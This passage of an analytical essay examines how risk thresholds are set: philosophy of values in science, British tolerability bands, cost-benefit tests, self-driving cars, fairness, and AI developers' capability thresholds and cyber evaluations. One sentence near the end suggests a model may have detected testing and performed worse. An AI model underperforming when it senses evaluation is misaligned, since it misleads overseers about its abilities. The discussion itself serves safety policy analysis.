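If some values are unavoidable, we need to know which are legitimate. Holman and Wilholt (2022), in *The new demarcation problem*, report a general consensus among philosophers in this field that values necessarily play a role in core areas of science. They want the debate to turn to how to separate legitimate influences from illegitimate ones, and they offer conditions that a good answer should meet but do not give the answer. Betz is among those who disagree with the consensus. Stamenkovic (2023), in *Straightening the ‘Value-Laden Turn’*, wants to minimise the influence of values when scientists decide whether to accept claims, but does not expect to exclude it.

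De Melo-Martín (2024), in *Concerns about Contextual Values in Science and the Legitimate/Illegitimate Distinction*, separates several worries that philosophers tend to conflate. She thinks two of them justify distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate values in science: values may distort the results, and scientists may impose their own values on everyone else.

Under Douglas's rule, which addresses distortion, values may help decide how much evidence is enough but may not replace evidence. De Melo-Martín gives the example of industry studies of bisphenol A, a chemical that mimics the hormone oestrogen. Some used a strain of rat unusually insensitive to oestrogen. Even a drug known to act like oestrogen had no effect on these rats, but the researchers left this result out of their publications.

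An AI company could make the same mistake by testing a model that refuses dangerous requests and reporting the refusals as a lack of ability. Anthropic avoided this in its trial by removing the safeguards first.

A company could follow Douglas's rule and still impose its values on others. Suppose it chooses the cut-off of 70 because it gives full weight to its own lost sales and almost none to the losses of possible victims. Its values affect only how much evidence it demands, so it has not distorted any result. But the people who would suffer from a miss had no say in the choice. De Melo-Martín concludes that the legitimacy of such values depends on whether the procedure for choosing them took account of the people affected.

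### What stays a matter of fact

Whether a model can help someone build a weapon doesn't depend on how much anyone fears it. Once people have agreed on what counts as a dangerous model, the number of errors a test makes at each cut-off doesn't depend on their fears either. Someone who cares only about profit and someone who cares only about safety should both accept that the lower cut-off in the example is better if a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm, and worse if it is less than nine times as bad.

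Douglas, following Hempel, also holds that whether evidence supports a hypothesis, given certain background assumptions, is a factual matter. Values can affect which assumptions a scientist adopts and how much support is enough. But they can't add to the support, so wanting a model to be safe is no reason to believe that it is.

She adds that the consequences of an error hardly matter when the chance of making one is tiny. Better evidence can therefore end a dispute about the burden of proof without anyone changing their values. If a much larger trial had found that Opus 4 multiplied scores by 1.1, with narrow margins of error, both the cautious rule and its opposite would probably have allowed ordinary safeguards. If it had found a multiple of 10, both would have required stronger ones. The choice of rule decided the case because the margins of error around 2.53 were wide enough to be compatible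 with either answer.

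## What could make a risk acceptable

An exact estimate of a risk doesn't settle whether anyone should run it. In the late 1990s, gas use killed about one in 1.5 million people in Great Britain each year, through fires, explosions and carbon monoxide poisoning. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), generally treats risks of that size as insignificant. But some of the incidents happened because landlords had avoided paying for simple checks on their tenants' heating, and HSE responded with firm enforcement.

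The tenants had accepted the risk only in that they lived with it, perhaps without knowing. HSE calls a risk tolerable if people are prepared to live with it for some benefit, confident that somebody is controlling it properly. A risk is acceptable if running it or imposing it on others is justified. People can put up with a risk that nobody should have imposed on them, or refuse one well worth taking, such as the risk of a vaccine that is far safer than the disease.

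### What people already put up with

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out what level of risk is acceptable from how people behave. He assumed that society had found a roughly satisfactory balance between the dangers and benefits of familiar technologies by trial and error, so their death rates could guide decisions about new ones. He concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones. The risk they accept also seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity twice as beneficial could be eight times as dangerous and still be acceptable.

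Regulators sometimes reason in a similar way. HSE proposes to treat the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. It based this limit on the risk from the installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, which ministers had judged "just tolerable" after improvements. HSE describes this as a level that society was prepared to tolerate, but ministers made that judgement, not the people living nearby.

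Behaviour is also poor evidence of acceptance when people misjudge the risk. Beckers and colleagues imagine a driverless car that has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash per trip at the speed limit, and half that chance at 80% of the limit. If death is a loss of 1,000,000 units and a slower journey a loss of 0.1, the expected loss is 1 at the higher speed and 0.6 at the lower one. Most buyers in the example still prefer the faster car, even after seeing the crash figures. Beckers and colleagues suggest that people treat such small chances as zero, though the buyers might instead value their time more than the example assumes. People can also overestimate small risks. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, many Americans drove instead of flying, and more people died as a result.

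The most serious problem with Starr's method is that people may have tolerated a risk because they had no better option. Lead glazes once poisoned many pottery workers in Britain. Cases fell after manufacturers developed safer glazes and the law required them. A regulator who treated the earlier level of poisoning as the level workers accepted would have had no reason to ask for safer glazes.

### What people say they would accept

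An alternative is to ask people. *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) asked 76 people in Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and to say how safe each ought to be. The participants considered many of the existing risks too high, which is evidence against Starr's assumption that society had already found a satisfactory balance. Like Starr's public, they allowed more risk where they saw more benefit and where exposure was voluntary. Most of them were members of a civic organisation or their spouses, so the study is better evidence that the two methods can give different results than of what the public wanted.

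People's answers also reflect more than the number of deaths. In *Beyond the Triplet*, Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026) list dread, the distribution of the consequences and a sense of control among the factors that shape how people see a risk. Some of these look like good reasons to object to a risk. A death count doesn't show, for example, whether all the danger falls on one neighbourhood. Others may be mistakes, since someone who fears flying more than driving may be wrong about which is safer.

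The University of Queensland's survey of 933 Australians applied this approach to AI. According to Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. It is hard to turn this into a limit, because aviation safety has several measures:

- A passenger's risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight, the figure Noetel uses.
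- Airlines had one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights between 2021 and 2025, according to ATC News' *IATA Releases 2025 Safety Report*.
- American guidance on aircraft design limits failures that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion per hour of flight, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains.

None of these is easy to apply to a chatbot. A limit of one death per 30 million conversations would allow a chatbot with 2 billion conversations a year to cause about 67 deaths annually.

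Noetel's headline figure is that the risk of an AI catastrophe is at least 4,000 times that of flying. It draws on forecasters with good records, who put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. Noetel doesn't explain the calculation in the article, but does compare the danger to five Dreamliner crashes a day. If each plane carried 330 people, those crashes would kill about 600,000 people a year. That is 4,000 times the 150 or so who die on commercial flights each year, so the figure probably compares annual deaths. With a 2% chance spread over 75 years, a catastrophe would have to kill about 2.25 billion people on average to produce that figure.

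Other assumptions give very different ratios. The table uses the 2% forecast, a world population of 8 billion and a period of 75 years.

| Comparison | AI risk as a multiple of flying |
|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, against a passenger's risk on one flight | 600,000 |
| Expected deaths a year, if a catastrophe kills everyone | About 14,000 |
| Expected deaths a year, if it kills a tenth of humanity | About 1,400 |
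| One person's risk over 75 years with two flights a year, if a catastrophe kills everyone | 4,000 |
| The same person's risk, if it kills a tenth of humanity | 400 |

The first row is the least meaningful, because it compares a risk over a few hours with a risk over most of a century. The other rows compare risks over the same period. The risk from AI is higher in every row, and in the last row it would stay higher unless the true chance of catastrophe were less than a 400th of the forecast. So Noetel's broad conclusion depends on forecasts of something that has never happened, but not on the figure of 4,000.

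The survey's questions about trade-offs are more useful than its question about aviation. About 80% of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would reject even a 1% risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. If the other half would accept that trade, at least 44% of respondents expected aviation-level safety but would also accept a far higher risk for a large enough benefit. These answers can be consistent, because only one of the two questions included a benefit.

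### Weighing costs against benefits

Economists would make the trade-off explicit by putting prices on both sides. They price a reduction in the risk of death using the value of a statistical life. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of death and would each pay £10 to remove it. Together they would pay £1 million to prevent one expected death.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) valued preventing a death at about £1 million in 2001, a figure taken from the appraisal of new roads. The US Department of Transportation used $13.2 million for 2023, several times as much even after inflation, so a safety measure could be worth its cost in the US but not in Britain. HSE stresses that its figure is a price for small reductions in risk spread over many people, not the value of any real person's life.

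How much people would pay to reduce a risk depends partly on how much money they have. If a regulator used local figures, a factory beside a poor town would need fewer safeguards than the same factory beside a rich one. A single national figure avoids this, but the regulator then no longer follows each person's own preferences.

HSE's *Valuation of health and safety benefits* also notes that people dread some deaths more than others, and HSE considers a higher value appropriate for risks that people are especially averse to. If a regulator values preventing a dreaded death at £2 million and an ordinary one at £1 million, it may spend £2 million to save one person when the same money could have saved two. That could still be right if the dread itself harms the people who live with it, but it is harder to defend if they dread the death because they misjudge how likely it is.

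American courts have a similar test for negligence. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose and sank while nobody was on board to look after it. Judge Learned Hand proposed that an owner is negligent if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*.

If a precaution only reduces the risk, the right comparison is between its cost and the reduction in expected loss. Suppose a filter for a chatbot costs $3 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $50 million loss from 10% to 5%. This reduces the expected yearly loss by $2.5 million, so under Hand's formula the company may leave the filter out. If the filter cost $2 million a year, leaving it out would be negligent.

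The formula gives companies a reason to take every precaution worth its cost and no others. But it treats a dollar saved by the company as equal to a dollar lost by a victim. In the first case, the company keeps its $3 million, and if the accident happens, the victims have no claim in negligence for their $50 million. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay for that loss whether or not it was careless.

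Neither method sets an upper limit on risk. If an activity is profitable enough and further safeguards are expensive enough, a comparison of costs and benefits can justify exposing a few people to a very high chance of death.

### Tolerability bands in Britain

British regulators combine cost–benefit analysis with such a limit. In 1986 Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE responded by dividing risks into three bands, and its 2001 guide defines the boundaries between them by one person's risk of death per year.

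| Band | Workers | The public | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing further, unless a reasonable measure is available |

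The figures are guidelines rather than legal limits, and HSE admits that the upper ones "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate in construction was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit for workers. HSE also takes into account factors that the bands don't include. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for adventure centres, even though the historical risk was low. The public expected a very high standard of care from organisations that look after young people.

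Most decisions about risk concern the middle band, where a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, describes this as weighing the risk of harm against the money, time or trouble needed to reduce it further. Unlike Hand's formula, the British test favours safety. Since a 1949 case about a coal mine, courts have generally expected employers to take a precaution unless its burden is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

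Suppose 1,000 people live near a chemical plant and each faces a 1 in 50,000 chance of being killed by it in a year. A new valve would halve the risk for 20 years, preventing 0.2 expected deaths (1,000 × 1/100,000 × 20). HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, valued a statistical life at about £1.65 million in 2008, so the benefit is about £330,000. A £1 million valve would cost about three times that.

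Hand's formula would not require the valve, but the British test might. The guidance mentions a suggested upper limit of 10 for the ratio of cost to benefit. It says the limit should rise as the risk approaches the unacceptable band, but also says it is unclear how. The plant could refuse to fit the valve if the limit were 2, but not if it were 5.

Some lawyers and politicians think the bias towards safety has gone too far. Burges Salmon, a law firm, quotes a 2011 judgment from the UK's highest court that called the test of gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the law. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promises to define "gross disproportion" in legislation. It also criticises the nuclear regulator's target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites, because the average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year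 from all sources.

The comparison with background radiation shows that the target is small, but whether reducing the dose that far wastes money depends on what each reduction costs. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, said in its statement *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) that the US nuclear regulator proposed in July 2026 to drop the American counterpart of ALARP. With only a fixed limit, a company already below it would have no duty to make further improvements, even cheap ones.

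HSE designed the bands for an individual's risk of death, so applying them to AI requires knowing who is at risk. If the 200 injuries a year in the earlier chatbot example were deaths, the average user's risk (1 in 250,000) would be in the tolerable band. But if all the deaths were among the 50,000 users in crisis, their risk (1 in 250) would be 40 times the limit for the public. The limits now set for AI models mostly concern catastrophes, for which individual risk is a less natural measure.

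### Self-driving cars and human drivers

When a machine takes over a human task, a simpler test is whether it does less harm than the person it replaces. This test suits self-driving cars best, because crash records exist for both the cars and human drivers.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo, compared the crash rate of its driverless cars with that of human drivers in the same cities. They found that the driverless cars had about 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death over the 56.7 million miles they had driven by January 2025.

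The result is strong evidence about injuries but weak evidence about deaths alone. In the United States, a little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers covering the same distance would probably have had fewer than one fatal crash. Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research organisation RAND, calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

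The comparison also depends on which human drivers are the baseline. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government's safety principles must aim for self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. Average crash rates include drunk, tired and reckless drivers, so matching careful and competent drivers is harder than matching the average.

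The two aims can conflict. In an invented example, nine careful drivers each cause one crash in a lifetime and a reckless one causes 11, for a total of 20 and an average of two. A self-driving car would cause 1.5, so if all ten drivers switched, the total would fall to 15. But the car causes more crashes than a careful and competent driver, so a regulator who insisted on the British standard would keep it off the road.

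The same example helps explain why people want more than parity. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites research by Nees, who found that most people rate their driving as above average, so they are not impressed by a car that beats the average driver. Most people can be right about this, as in the example, where nine of the ten drivers are safer than average and would each cause more crashes if they switched. The main gain comes from replacing the reckless driver, who may be the least willing to switch.

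The paper also cites an experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which people wanted self-driving cars to be substantially safer than human drivers before accepting them. Shariff and colleagues attributed such demands partly to distrust of algorithms, greater outrage when a machine causes harm, and a preference for human control even when the outcomes are identical. A regulator who gave full weight to that last preference would have to accept additional deaths.

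Requiring self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers by some margin is easier to justify. A software fault can affect every car in a fleet on the same day, whereas human drivers mostly make mistakes independently. A margin also allows for error in the estimates. But a regulator who waits for a very large margin keeps human drivers on the road longer. If human drivers killed 1,000 people a year in some region and self-driving cars would kill 700 in their place, each year of delay would mean 300 more deaths.

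Matching human performance is a less helpful standard where humans perform badly or where there is no human record. An AI recruiter that discriminates slightly less than a biased manager is an improvement, but the applicants it rejects unfairly still have a complaint. No human employee provides a baseline for software that millions of people consult at once.

### Consent and the exchange of risks

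Someone who agrees to a danger seems to have much less to complain about than someone who is forced to face it. This is one reason to allow workers more risk than the public, since workers usually know something about the danger and are paid. HSE's limit for workers is ten times its limit for the public. Starr's factor of 1,000 is much larger, but it compares voluntary and involuntary activities in general.

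Consent does little to make a risk acceptable unless people understand the risk and can refuse it. A chatbot user who clicks "I agree" probably doesn't know how often the chatbot gives dangerous replies, and a job applicant may have to accept an automated interview or give up on the job. Troxell and colleagues add that the word "risk" implies people are willing to accept the danger, when they may not be.

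Consent also can't be a general requirement. Every driver slightly endangers every pedestrian nearby, so nobody could drive if each pedestrian had a veto. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. On this view, I may endanger you by driving because you may endanger me in the same way and we both benefit from the roads.

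On this view, a risk can be unacceptable even when total benefits exceed total costs. Suppose a company's AI system for monitoring warehouse workers lowers prices for customers but causes injuries by speeding up the work. The customers' savings might be worth more than the injuries cost, but the workers are not taking part in an exchange unless they get higher pay, better protection or something else in return.

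It is hard to decide which risks and benefits the system includes. The same workers may benefit from cheap deliveries and from medicines that other AI systems helped to develop. Almost any imposed risk can look like part of a good bargain if every benefit of modern life counts. But if each risk must be offset by its own benefits, Hansson's condition comes close to restoring the veto.

### Equal harm, unequally shared

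Two policies can have the same expected harm and still differ in fairness. Beckers and colleagues compare a policy that is certain to harm one particular person with a policy that gives each of *n* people a 1 in *n* chance of the same harm. The expected number of victims is one in both cases, but many people find it worse to single somebody out.

Contractualists can explain this reaction. They hold that a principle is justified only if nobody could reasonably reject it, and they consider each person's objection separately instead of adding the objections together. The person singled out has a very strong objection, while someone who faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm has a much weaker one.

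In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), the philosopher Johann Frick tests this reasoning on a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a permanent disability. Another would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Every parent could reasonably choose the second for their own child, although about 1,000 children would die. Now suppose doctors know in advance which 1,000 children the second vaccine will fail to protect. Those children gain nothing from it, and the first would have saved them. Frick thinks their objection is decisive in this case.

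Critics reply that about 1,000 children die either way, and that not knowing their names shouldn't make the deaths easier to justify. The same problem arises with AI, because better data can turn a risk shared by all users into a near-certainty for a few. If a company learns which users a chatbot is likely to harm, it can no longer defend the chatbot by arguing that everyone faces only a small risk. That gives companies another reason not to look for harm, unless regulators also hold them responsible for what they could easily have learned.

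Beckers and colleagues discuss a proposal to adjust expected harm by weighting each probability according to how people perceive it. The result depends on whether people ignore small chances or exaggerate them. Suppose 1,000 people each face a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm. If they treat that chance as zero, the weighted harm is 0, and spreading the risk looks better than harming one person for certain. If they treat it as 1 in 200, the weighted harm is 5, and harming one person looks better. Such weights may predict how people will react to a risk, but they are a poor guide to whether it is fair.

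A policy that harms 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 seems much worse if the victims all come from one poor minority than if they are random members of the population. Beckers and colleagues therefore add up the harm to individuals and add a penalty, α, if the average harm in a protected group exceeds the population's average by more than a set amount, β.

Suppose each victim suffers one unit of harm, β is 0.05 and α is 500. Policy A harms 1,000 people, all from a group of 5,000, while policy B harms 1,400 people at random. Under A, the average harm is 0.2 in the group and 0.01 in the whole population, so the penalty α applies and A scores 1,500. B has a lower score of 1,400 and ranks better, although it harms 400 more people. If α were 300, A would score 1,300 and rank better than B.

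The penalty determines how many additional victims a society would accept to avoid concentrating harm on one group. Someone also has to list the protected groups in advance. The groups need not be ethnic. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a new freeway that harms one mixed, middle-class neighbourhood. For a chatbot, the list might include teenagers or people in crisis.

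## The thresholds now set for AI

Britain's limit of a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death for members of the public is a risk threshold, which is defined by an amount of risk. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are defined by what a model can do, such as giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve companies' safety policies.

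### Why developers limit abilities

A company can measure a model's abilities by testing it. To estimate a risk, it would also need to know how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are, and how well society could defend itself. Intelligence agencies have some of that information, while the companies know what their models can do and how people use them.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that risk thresholds are still better in principle, because a capability threshold can restrict an ability that turns out to be harmless. A company that sets one threshold for cyberattacks and another for biological weapons may also accept far more risk from one than from the other without noticing. If it stated both risks in expected deaths or dollars, it could compare them. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for the company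 to see a risk estimate first and then decide that the risk is acceptable.

A company that knows the risk threshold can adjust its estimate to meet it instead of reducing the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that different assessors each estimate one step towards the harm. They regard the unreliability of risk estimates as the main limitation of risk thresholds.

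They therefore recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. The company first decides how much risk is too much. It then models how an ability could lead to harm and works out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed its limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company mainly relies on when deciding whether to train or release a model.

Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a successful attack. Experts believe that ten groups try each year, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI. The model may raise each group's chance to 2 in 10,000, so the capability threshold is the test score at which experts expect a model to double an attacker's chance. If 100 groups try, the same limit allows an increase of only 10%. The right threshold therefore depends on the number of attackers,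 which tests of the model can't measure.

A risk threshold also has to specify which harms it covers. American rules for rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three. The total risk allowed rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, even though the stated limit more than tripled.

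### Three companies' frameworks

The companies' policies are most similar in wording on biological weapons. The table compares each company's lower threshold, or its only one, in the policy versions that Anterola and colleagues examined.

| Company | What triggers stronger safeguards | Baseline | What is left vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (April 2026) | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons | None in the threshold's wording | How much help is significant, and which test results would show it |
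| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI (stated for cyberattacks) | Where severe scale begins |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Tools available in 2021 | How much assistance is meaningful |

Google DeepMind's version comes closest to a risk threshold, because it refers to expected harm, but it doesn't give an amount.

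A word like "significantly" can leave a threshold unclear, as Anthropic's experience shows. The company's higher threshold concerns helping expert-backed teams with weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic acknowledged that the wording, "at face value", already fitted many models. It considered this reading too literal, judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, and said it would probably revise the text. Anthropic may be right about the danger, but a threshold does little to constrain a company that can set aside its literal meaning after testing a model.

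The April 2026 policy also no longer names in advance the tests that would show a model had crossed a threshold. It calls instead for "a compelling argument" that the model does not significantly raise the chance of catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 a year earlier, it had a figure of 2.8 to compare the result with.

The companies differ more on cyberattacks. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated intrusion into a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. OpenAI classed its model as "High", which led to extra safeguards and an access programme for trusted users. Anthropic had dropped the cyberattack category from its policy in February, so the policy had no threshold for the stronger result to trigger. Anthropic could still take precautions, but outsiders had no commitment to check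 them against.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a second level, "Critical". The company doesn't release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and it requires safeguards that do the same for a Critical model even during development. In August 2026, it began rewriting the framework after its model Astra came close to the Critical level for cyberattacks, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

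Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had become the company's first model to reach the Critical level. With the right tools, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Reaching this threshold, the highest one, led to stronger safeguards for release rather than a ban. The decision depended on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimized" the risk, a standard that doesn't specify how much reduction is enough.

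### From thresholds to safety cases

OpenAI now wants to add safety cases, which Google DeepMind has already tried with Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any reinforcement learning run on an advanced model continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers a model's progress from research to use by staff to public release. A safety review has to assess both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to each new stage, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the evidence falls short of OpenAI's standard, the company may stop training or withhold the model.

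Under a capability threshold, a model can pass because a weak test failed to detect a dangerous ability. In a good safety case, the company would have to explain why the test would have detected such an ability if the model had it. But the reviewer still needs a limit on acceptable risk. One company could soundly argue that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000, and another that it is below 1 in a million. Without a limit, the reviewer could not tell whether either risk was low enough.

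### A common measure for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues tried to translate the companies' wording into limits that outsiders could check. For misuse, they start from expected harm. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year (*N*) by the chance that an attempt succeeds (*P*) and the harm from a success (*h*). They do this with and without AI, and add up the differences:

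added harm = Σ (*N*₁ × *P*₁ × *h*₁ − *N*₀ × *P*₀ × *h*₀),

where 1 stands for the world with the AI model and 0 for the world without it. They then adjust the total for how the company releases the model. Public access through the developer's own service counts as 1, and access for vetted customers counts as less. A model that anyone can download may count as more than 1, because users can remove its safeguards.

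Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at some fraud, 10% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The yearly harm is $100 million. If a model raises the attempts to 1,200 and the success rate to 15%, the harm rises to $180 million, so the model adds $80 million. If vetting customers cuts exposure to a tenth, the model adds $8 million.

Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion in harm a year. They compare this with the $1 billion in California's definition of catastrophic risk, but only as a rough reference point, because the law counts damage from a single incident while their estimate adds up a year of mostly small crimes. They don't claim that any one incident would reach $1 billion.

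### $500 billion or $16.6 billion

The estimate depends on how much harm cybercrime does without AI. Anterola and colleagues use $500 billion a year worldwide, from an earlier study that combined victim surveys with security spending. That study's 90% confidence interval is $100 billion to $1 trillion. In 2024, victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 859,532 complaints. Anterola and colleagues treat the $16.6 billion as a lower bound because it includes only reported losses.

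All their dollar figures are proportional to the baseline. In the table, the $500 billion row gives their own results, and the other rows scale those results to other baselines. The last column assumes that defenders' use of AI completely cancels the added harm from common, low-skill crimes such as phishing, which make up 73% of the total.

| Yearly cybercrime without AI | Harm added by public access | The same, if defences cancel the low-skill part |
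|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $135.8 billion | $36.5 billion |
| $500 billion | $67.9 billion | $18.3 billion |
| $100 billion | $13.6 billion | $3.7 billion |
| $16.6 billion (reported to the FBI) | $2.3 billion | $0.6 billion |

The added harm from public access exceeds the $1 billion reference point even with the FBI's baseline, so the choice of baseline alone doesn't change the verdict. To get below $1 billion, the company's safeguards would have to cut exposure by about 98.5% with the $500 billion baseline, but by only 56% with the FBI's. With both the FBI's baseline and strong defences, the added harm falls below the reference point.

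The verdict on access for vetted customers is less stable, because the figure is below $1 billion with the central baseline but could exceed that near the top of the range. The study's other inputs, including the effect of each safeguard, are illustrative assumptions, so the table shows only how much the baseline matters.

Anterola and colleagues propose requiring a company to strengthen its safeguards once a model's success rate on the simulated intrusion is distinguishable from zero. This trigger doesn't rely on these dollar figures. Testers would fix the number of attempts and the amount of computing power in advance, because models do better with more computing power.

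The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, which is meant to keep one lucky run from triggering it. But with the type of interval it uses, a single success is always enough to meet that requirement. One success in 10 attempts, for example, gives an interval of about 0.3% to 45%. The chance of triggering the rule therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 2% would trigger it in 18% of tests with 10 attempts and in 87% of tests with 100.

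The study doesn't estimate the harm from AI that automates AI research, because nothing like it has happened before. It proposes setting the limit at a model that makes AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for three months, which could fit all three companies' wording.

### Why biology gave no number

The same formula produced no figure for biological weapons. Researchers can check estimates about cybercrime against records of real attacks, but sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that Anterola and colleagues put their base rate at effectively zero. Nobody has observed how often such an attempt succeeds from start to finish, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three quantities but cannot check their estimates against real outcomes.

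Tests of AI models don't fill the gap. A suitable test would cover the whole process, leave room for better models to score higher, and have support from researchers outside the company that designed it. Anterola and colleagues found none that did all three. Leading models already score near the maximum on some tests of knowledge, and few tests cover the steps that need materials or practical skill.

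Anthropic's trials with experts come closest, but other researchers can't repeat them. In one series, Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97. The company then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the reported results had no margins of error, so the differences may be noise. Opus 4.6 may also have detected that it was being tested and performed worse as a result.

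Anterola and colleagues could only describe what a future limit might look like. For example, a model might cross it by doubling an attacker's chance of success, mainly by helping with the most difficult steps. How much risk this adds depends on the original chance. Doubling a chance of 1 in 100 adds 10,000 times as much risk as doubling a chance of 1 in a million. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want thresholds to use absolute increases, pointing out that 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. Converting the ratio into an absolute increase would require the attacker's baseline chance of success, which nobody knows.

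### Marginal risk and rivals' models

When AI adds to an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues think a threshold should usually limit marginal risk, the increase that the AI causes. A threshold on total cybercrime, for example, would hold a company responsible for crimes its AI had no part in. But they find it unclear whether the baseline should include existing AI systems and, if so, which companies' systems should count.

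Suppose the yearly chance of some catastrophe is 1%, and each company is allowed to add 0.1 percentage points. Ten companies release models in turn, and each treats the earlier models as part of the baseline. Every company stays within its limit, but the chance doubles to 2%. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies also include in the baseline the models they expect rivals to release, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

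A company could reply that attackers can already use a rival's model. If that model is just as capable and has no safeguards, restricting a second one prevents little harm and inconveniences legitimate users. That argument can be correct for a single decision, but it raises the problem of preemption again, because each company can argue that the harm would have happened anyway, and no company has to take responsibility for the total harm.

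A fixed baseline prevents this drift. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 doesn't change when a rival releases something new, and California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't let a developer count another company's general-purpose model as part of the baseline. But in the example, a fixed baseline of 1% would let the first company use up the whole allowance, so somebody would have to divide it among the ten companies. A fixed baseline is better for limiting the total risk from AI, while a current one is better for predicting the effect of one more release. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI uses marginal risk to take other developers' behaviour into account, so its threshold for biology may have a fixed baseline while its wider assessment does not.

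The companies acknowledge that they depend on one another. Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind says its framework will protect society only if other developers provide similar protection. OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory safety rules based on capabilities, and plans to work on shared standards with other companies in the meantime. A common minimum that also applied to rivals would weaken the excuse that one of them has already released something worse.

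### Acceptable residual risk in EU law

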